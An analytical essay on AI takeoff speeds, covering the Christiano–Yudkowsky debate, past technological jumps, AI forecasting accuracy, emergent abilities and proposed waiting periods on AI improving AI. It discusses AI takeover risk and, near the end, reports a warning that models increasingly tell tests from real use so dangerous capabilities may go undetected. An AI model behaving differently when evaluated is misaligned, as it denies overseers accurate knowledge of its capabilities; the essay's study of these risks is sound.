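Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate, which also produced the estimate that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule, was mainly about how much warning there would be before AI transformed the world. Both thought that AI could eventually transform or destroy the world, but Christiano expected the transformation to be visible for years beforehand. Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), quotes a test that Christiano proposed in 2018, which was whether world output, then doubling about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

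Christiano argues that large jumps become rarer as a technology grows more important. When a technology is worth a lot of money, many people try to improve it, and they make each improvement soon after it becomes possible. He also used investment to explain why AI performance jumped further in Go than in chess.

A new idea also usually starts out worse than the method it will replace. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed years of work before it was useful for travel. Christiano argues that in a small field nobody pays attention to the new method until it is ahead, whereas in a large field people notice it and start investing well before then. An observer of a large field can therefore track the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He thought deep learning already looked like an industry that was scaling up predictably, with fewer and fewer big surprises.

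These were claims about what usually happens. Christiano gave about a 30% chance that AI would fail his four-year test, and a 10–20% chance of the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky described.

### Yudkowsky's case for sudden change

Yudkowsky thought that the aggregate measures Christiano favoured, such as world GDP, were smooth for reasons unrelated to AI. World GDP combines more separate things than almost any other measure. If one stage of production suddenly becomes ten times cheaper, the other stages and regulations still limit output, so GDP can stay on trend while one of its parts jumps. He expected AI to have little effect on GDP until a system became capable enough to bypass the human economy altogether.

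He also objected that people often choose the smooth measure afterwards. In one exchange in Alexander's summary, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that you can't tell from a perplexity score when a model will become useful for something new. Yudkowsky added that even as the world ended, someone could probably look back and find smooth trends. Christiano replied that he would happily predict gradual change in other measures, such as the money people pay for AI, if Yudkowsky would name one he cared about.

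Yudkowsky's third argument concerns thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio between them:

neutrons after n generations = starting number × factor^n

If each generation of neutrons in a reactor is 0.999 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactors are almost identical in design, and a plot of the factor over time would be smooth. Yudkowsky thought that AI able to improve itself could have a similar threshold.

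His other main example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They share most of their biology, but only humans build reactors and spaceships, so a fairly small change in design apparently had enormous consequences. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and so should find the easy improvements early, before they accumulate. Alexander found this convincing enough to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight.

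### Which past technologies resemble AI?

Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, while Christiano compared it with computers, semiconductors and chess engines. Alexander points out that there are so many things to compare AI to that people can get whatever result they want. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were close to the limit of how sudden a technology could be. Yudkowsky doubted that bridges and ships were relevant.

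Deployed AI systems provide direct evidence, without an analogy to other technologies. None of their jumps seems close in size to the one in explosives. Stockfish's jump equaled one to two years of earlier progress, and the first reasoning model's equaled about one. Both products already had a great deal of money or effort behind them. This is close to what Christiano would predict.

Google Translate and hurricane forecasting are harder for him to explain, because both had attracted heavy investment and still made roughly ten years of progress in one jump. These jumps don't fit Yudkowsky's comparisons well either, because several weaker versions of each new method came first.

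### An invention or an industry?

Christiano could answer that many people were working on translation in 2016, but few on neural translation. Google had only three people on its neural system until that spring. He gave Yudkowsky a similar answer in November 2021, when Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from much less play than its predecessors. By one estimate, the earlier program MuZero would have needed four times as much play to match it. Christiano wasn't very surprised, because he guessed that the two previous yearly gains had been about fourfold and twofold. He also noted that few people had tried hard on that particular test.

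Yudkowsky replied that the line of research that leads to the most powerful AI might also be one that few people had worked on for a couple of years. A reader of the debate argued more generally that almost any surprise comes from an uncrowded field if the field is defined narrowly enough, so Christiano's rule yields a prediction only if someone sets the field's boundary in advance.

Christiano responded that the history of technology should settle the dispute. If small groups with new approaches regularly overtook whole industries, the histories of solar panels, rockets and semiconductors would show it, and he thought such cases made up a small share of progress. AI Impacts' results mostly support him, since large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of progress even in a sample chosen to contain them.

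The same event can count as a jump or not, depending on whether one looks at invention or industry. Nuclear weapons brought a gain in explosive power per unit of weight equal to thousands of years of earlier progress, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in power per dollar. The project that developed them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. In machine translation, the best neural networks improved fairly steadily from year to year, while Google's product jumped in 2016.

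Intercontinental missiles show how Yudkowsky and Christiano could both be right about one event. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start out at about 7,000 knots. The first one that could make the crossing therefore had to be far faster than any aeroplane, and AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. But Grace notes that anyone who had been watching rocket speeds could have predicted it. Yudkowsky would expect the sudden jump, which came from the minimum speed needed for the crossing, and Christiano would expect the rise in rocket speeds to be visible beforehand.

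However, a visible trend doesn't always lead to a good forecast. Macduff Hughes, who ran Google Translate, guessed that a switch would take three years, but it took nine months. Stockfish took two years to adopt NNUE from shogi, which counts against the idea that crowded fields quickly pick up every easy gain.

### From a jump in one product to a jump in the world

A large gain in one product can make little difference to the larger system it is part of. In 2025, for example, the AI cyclone model predicted Atlantic storm tracks better than physics-based models did, but the official forecasts that the public relies on hardly reflected that lead.

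Christiano and Yudkowsky would both have expected this, because Christiano predicts that one invention rarely moves a whole industry and Yudkowsky predicts that bottlenecks will keep an invention's effects from showing up in the totals. The deployed cases therefore can't settle their main disagreement, which is over what happens when AI takes over the work of improving AI. Human engineers designed every replacement, from the neural acoustic model to the cyclone model, even when the old system supplied the training data.

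A jump may matter more as a sign of faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Among deployed systems, the faster progress was often modest or brief.

On AI that improves AI, Christiano argued that systems that are mediocre at it will come before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the gap between them might be a month, or even an hour. A scenario that Christiano sketched in the debate shows how little comfort a gradual start might offer. Suppose AI output has been doubling once a year. Then AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The total time for all the remaining doublings is

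6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

Growth would have to hit some physical limit before the twelve months were up, but most of the change would still happen within a year. Christiano thought this version unlikely. If each doubling took 90% as long as the last, the same formula gives 60 months, and at 99% it gives 50 years. METR's assessment at Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but the outcome depends on how much each round of improvement shortens the next, and nobody has measured that well.

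### The Olympiad bet

The two men found it hard to agree on a bet, because both expected steady trends in the near future. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025, and took Yudkowsky's figure as 16%. They scored the bet in bits:

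credit to Yudkowsky if AI won gold = log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano if it didn't = log₂(92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit means an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano later agreed that a much smaller adjustment would be reasonable, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One commenter doubted that this met the exact terms of the bet but thought it came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Others who revisited the debate said he had won.

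The bet is a poor test of whether progress is sudden, because fast, smooth progress would also have produced a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at about this level. In May 2025, for example, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think model had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. Christiano was therefore wrong about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but not necessarily about how smoothly it would improve.

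### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

People who returned to the debate after the Olympiad result were divided. Some gave Christiano a slight advantage, because he had predicted steadier improvement in programming and large investment in AI before it reached human level. Others pointed out that AI was passing harder and harder tests while its effect on the economy stayed fairly small, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

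Christiano now expects very rapid change. He estimates a one in three chance that, on the current course, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In lectures the same month, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He expects AI itself to accelerate progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). According to Mowshowitz's summary, he advises pausing work on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

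This is mostly a change of date, though it sounds like a concession to Yudkowsky. Christiano had written in 2021 that if powerful AI came within ten years, the final stage would be very fast, perhaps about a year and very likely more than two months. He didn't expect it to come so early. But his four-year test looks likely to fail if superintelligence arrives that soon, because output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and the world economy has come nowhere near that.

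Events have matched his view more closely on whether there would be warning. Alexander described a fast takeoff as one in which the conventional view would still be that transformative AI was thirty years away. By late 2026, many researchers and heads of AI companies expected it within a few years, largely because they had watched the trends.

Much of the argument has since moved from whether progress will be smooth to how fast it will be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

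In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra makes the disagreement concrete by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. An answer of ten would mean gains nearly as large as the cyclone model's every year in all of those fields.

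## Forecasting when a jump is possible

At the start of 2016, a forecaster who extended Google Translate's own record would have expected a gain of less than one BLEU point over the next year, but the neural system brought a gain of seven points. The record covered only the phrase-based method, so it contained no information about that method's replacement. A product's past rate of improvement is a reasonable guide only while its developers keep the same method.

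### Which trend to extend

The research frontier includes the challenger, so it can show a switch coming. In translation, neural networks outscored the phrase-based system on a public test in 2015, the year before Google switched to them. A forecaster could have used the old trend up to the switch and the frontier after it. The hard part is predicting the date, which even Google's managers disagreed about by years. If the challenger leads by 7 points and the forecaster misses the date by a year, the forecast is off by about 7 points throughout that year.

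Extending the frontier works best when several groups publish comparable results and only cost or speed keeps the method out of products. It works less well when a company's private data changes the outcome, as Google's probably did. It is useless for a method with no published results, such as the one behind o1.

A jump on one test moves a combined scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index only a little, because the index draws on dozens of tests. It can also keep rising after some of those tests reach their ceilings. This is partly why a forecast of the index made just before o1 would have been only slightly too low a year later. But the index can't predict performance on one particular job, which is what a hurricane centre or a translation service needs to know.

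### Adding jumps to the trend

Some jumps give no warning. A simple way to allow for them is to assume steady growth plus jumps that arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. With progress measured in years at the ordinary rate:

progress in T years = T + number of jumps × size of each jump

chance of at least one jump = 1 − e^(−λT)

Each jump in the table is assumed to be worth ten years. Progress has at least a 95% chance of staying at or below the level in the last column.

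| λ per year | Chance of a jump within ten years | Average progress in ten years | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 0.01 | 10% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.05 | 39% | 15 years | 30 years |

Even in the bottom row, the most likely outcome is no jump. A forecaster who ignored jumps would be right more often than not, but their upper limit would be 20 years too low. Forecasters also have to leave past jumps out of the ordinary rate, or they will count them twice.

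Nearly everything in the table depends on λ, and nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 is for jumps of a century or more in technology generally. Deployed systems with long records give another rough estimate. The records for chess engines since 1984, speech recognition from 1995 to 2017, Google Translate since 2006 and hurricane forecasts since 1970 add up to about 140 years. They include two jumps equal to around ten years of earlier progress, or 0.014 a year, which implies a 13% chance per decade. But with only two events, a 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025 to 0.045 a year, or from 2% to 36% per decade. The estimate is probably also too high, because Translate and hurricane forecasting are famous partly for their jumps.

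The rate λ also depends on the size of the jump. Jumps worth a year or two of earlier work, like Stockfish's and o1's, must be more common than jumps worth ten years. λ is also unlikely to be constant over time, since a jump is much more likely when a strong challenger is nearly ready.

### How forecasts of AI have done

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The third tests whether a program can recognize actions in videos, and the fourth tests whether it can recognize images altered to fool it. In the first year, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

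The largest error was on the MATH benchmark, where forecasters predicted 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. That score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which was released on the day the forecasts came due. The best earlier score was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if Google had released Minerva a day later.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned that larger models alone were improving very slowly and that real progress would need better algorithms. That was correct, and the algorithms arrived within about a year and a half. The forecasters had little else to go on, because few people had tried to get a high score. When a score is low and few people have tried to raise it, forecasters have good reason to give a wide range of outcomes. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record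 that Steinhardt paid separately, had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 by listing possible improvements, such as more training data and better prompting, and estimating what each might add. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. Most of the improvements he had listed happened. The Hypermind forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

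A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Most of these questions weren't about AI, though, and many concerned things that change slowly.

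More recent forecasts have mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the end of 2024. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. Many respondents therefore made their forecasts after the biggest jump had happened.

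In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd made formal forecasts for the end of 2026 that were higher than most. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that some were still much too low. The table compares selected forecasts with what happened. An error counts as a missed jump if one release accounts for most of it, and otherwise as a wrong estimate of the trend's slope.

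| Question | Forecast | Result | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypermind, made August 2021** | | | |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Jump |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Slope too low |
| Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slope too high |
| Videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Small |
| **Survey, made around the end of 2024** | | | |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Small |
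| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slope too high |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Slope too low |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Slope too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Slope too low |
| **Todd, made August 2025** | | | |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Slope too low |
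| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Slope too low |

Only one of these errors clearly reflects a jump. The labels are partly guesswork, because we can't tell from two scores a year apart whether progress between them was steady. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI finds that even a corrected figure and an optimistic growth rate would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

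Todd attributes the forecasting errors mainly to misjudging the rate of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Reasoning models probably caused some of that faster progress. The first of them brought a gain equal to only about a year of earlier progress, and forecasters mostly erred by underestimating the progress that followed.

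Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within three years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. OpenAI's 2025 revenue, however, slightly exceeded the scenario's figure.

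The largest error was about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. This is hard to classify as a jump or as gradual progress, because there were no earlier scores from which to project a trend.

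### Warning signs before deployment

A jump might be coming if the new method improves faster than the old one on public tests, if rivals get similar results, or if a known obstacle such as slow speed is about to disappear. The table applies these three signs to seven changes in deployed systems, using only what outsiders could have known beforehand.

| Case | Faster on public tests | Similar results from rivals | Obstacle about to fall |
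|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 2012 | Yes, from 2009 | Yes | Yes, speed |
| Google Translate, 2016 | Yes, from 2015 | Yes | Clear only inside Google |
| Google Translate, 2020 | Yes, from 2017 | Yes | No |
| Stockfish, 2020 | In shogi from 2018, in chess for weeks | Yes | Yes, no graphics card needed |
| o1-preview, 2024 | No | No | No |
| Hurricane tracks, 2025 | Yes, from 2022 | Yes | No |
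| Hurricane intensity, 2025 | No | No | No |

The first two signs would have flagged five of the seven cases, four of them about a year or more ahead. For Stockfish, only someone who followed shogi programming would have had that much notice. The third sign was visible in just two cases. In each of the two cases where the signs gave no warning, a single company developed the method and published little that would have revealed its results before people could use it.

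This test is generous, because the same cases suggested the signs. It also ignores false alarms. After AlphaZero, chess programs with large neural networks improved quickly for more than two years and Stockfish kept its handwritten evaluation. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of a big jump in the next two years, and the signs appear before 70% of jumps but also in 20% of two-year periods without one. Then

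chance of a jump, given the signs = (0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 16%

With these invented numbers, the signs triple the chance of a jump, but it remains unlikely. The real false-alarm rate is unknown because companies rarely announce failed replacements.

Companies can see much more than outsiders. Google, for example, knew about its 7-point gain half a year before the launch. Companies also know more about how far their AI research has been automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, calls this automation the most relevant leading indicator of possible discontinuities. According to the report, outsiders' estimates from indirect signals are likely to be far less reliable than the companies' own monitoring. But a company has little reason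 to share such figures if its competitors don't.

### When the jump is in the scoring

A pass-or-fail test can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose an answer needs 20 steps, all of which must be right, and each step is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of a correct answer = p^20

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must be right, and each new model halves the error rate per step. Accuracy per step might go from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The share of correct final answers would then go from almost zero to 1%, 12%, 36% and 60%. Someone who saw only the final answers would conclude that the first two models couldn't do the task and that the third had suddenly begun to learn it.

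Much of the debate over "emergent abilities" in language models is about this effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results wouldn't predict it. On arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then rose sharply.

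Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the leap often came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct digits, its arithmetic improved smoothly as the model got larger. On a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two strict scoring rules. They also produced apparent leaps in image networks by choosing a similarly strict score.

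The leaps still matter, because an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit is useless to most people. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they can choose it beforehand and know how it relates to the result they care about. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about smooth trends that people find afterwards.

Later work partly supports both positions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss and found that on some tasks performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed that multiple-choice results are particularly hard to predict because the score depends on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers on offer, as well as to the right one. Snell and colleagues (2024) found a partial remedy in briefly training small models on the task itself, which makes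 the ability appear at a smaller scale. In their best cases, they could use this to predict when the ability would appear without that training, in models with up to four times as much training compute.

Percentages can mislead forecasters even when progress is steady. Todd had failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is like going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), correct for this at both ends of the scale. On FrontierMath, the rise from 40.7% to 94% is more than twice as large as the rise from 2% to 24% in percentage points, but in log-odds the two rises are 3.1 and 2.7 units.

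All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jumps in Translate or Stockfish, because BLEU gives partial credit and Elo counts draws as well as wins. But MATH accepts only correct final answers, so its scoring probably exaggerated Minerva's jump.

### Safety rules that assume steady progress

If regulators schedule safety tests by expected progress, a jump can leave a dangerous gap between tests. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 110 days, so a regulator that tests models every six months would expect it to roughly triple between tests. A jump equal to a year of progress at that pace would multiply it by another ten. The next models tested would then have about thirty times the horizon of the last ones, and companies might already have been using them for months. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers based on what AI can do, such as reassessing plans once it can complete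 software projects of several weeks on its own.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a rule triggered by a new model rather than a date. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposed a pause but outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under this limit, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

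Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

Lifland expects a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait to delay it by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two estimates aren't independent, because both use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organization. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research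 continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

After a large jump, researchers would have to spend the wait working with a model much weaker than the new one, so each day of waiting would slow them down more than after a small jump. The rule would therefore restrain companies most when a new model had surprised them, which is an advantage over a fixed schedule. But that is also when companies would have the strongest reason to argue that the new model wasn't "significantly" more capable.

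Applying that word requires a measure, and the measure could miss a jump. An index of many tests might barely move if a model improved greatly at one dangerous task. A company might also improve an existing model with better tools or more compute per answer, and it isn't obvious that this would start a new waiting period. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement.

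The waiting period also restricts only using a model to improve later ones. It wouldn't by itself delay a public release, though Amodei's plan includes separate risk assessments and mandatory testing. Those tests may not find every problem in 60 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Evaluators can reuse old tests on a model that is only a little better than the last one, because its weaknesses should mostly be familiar. After a jump, they may have to write new tests first, so the agency would need to decide early in the 60 days whether to extend the wait.
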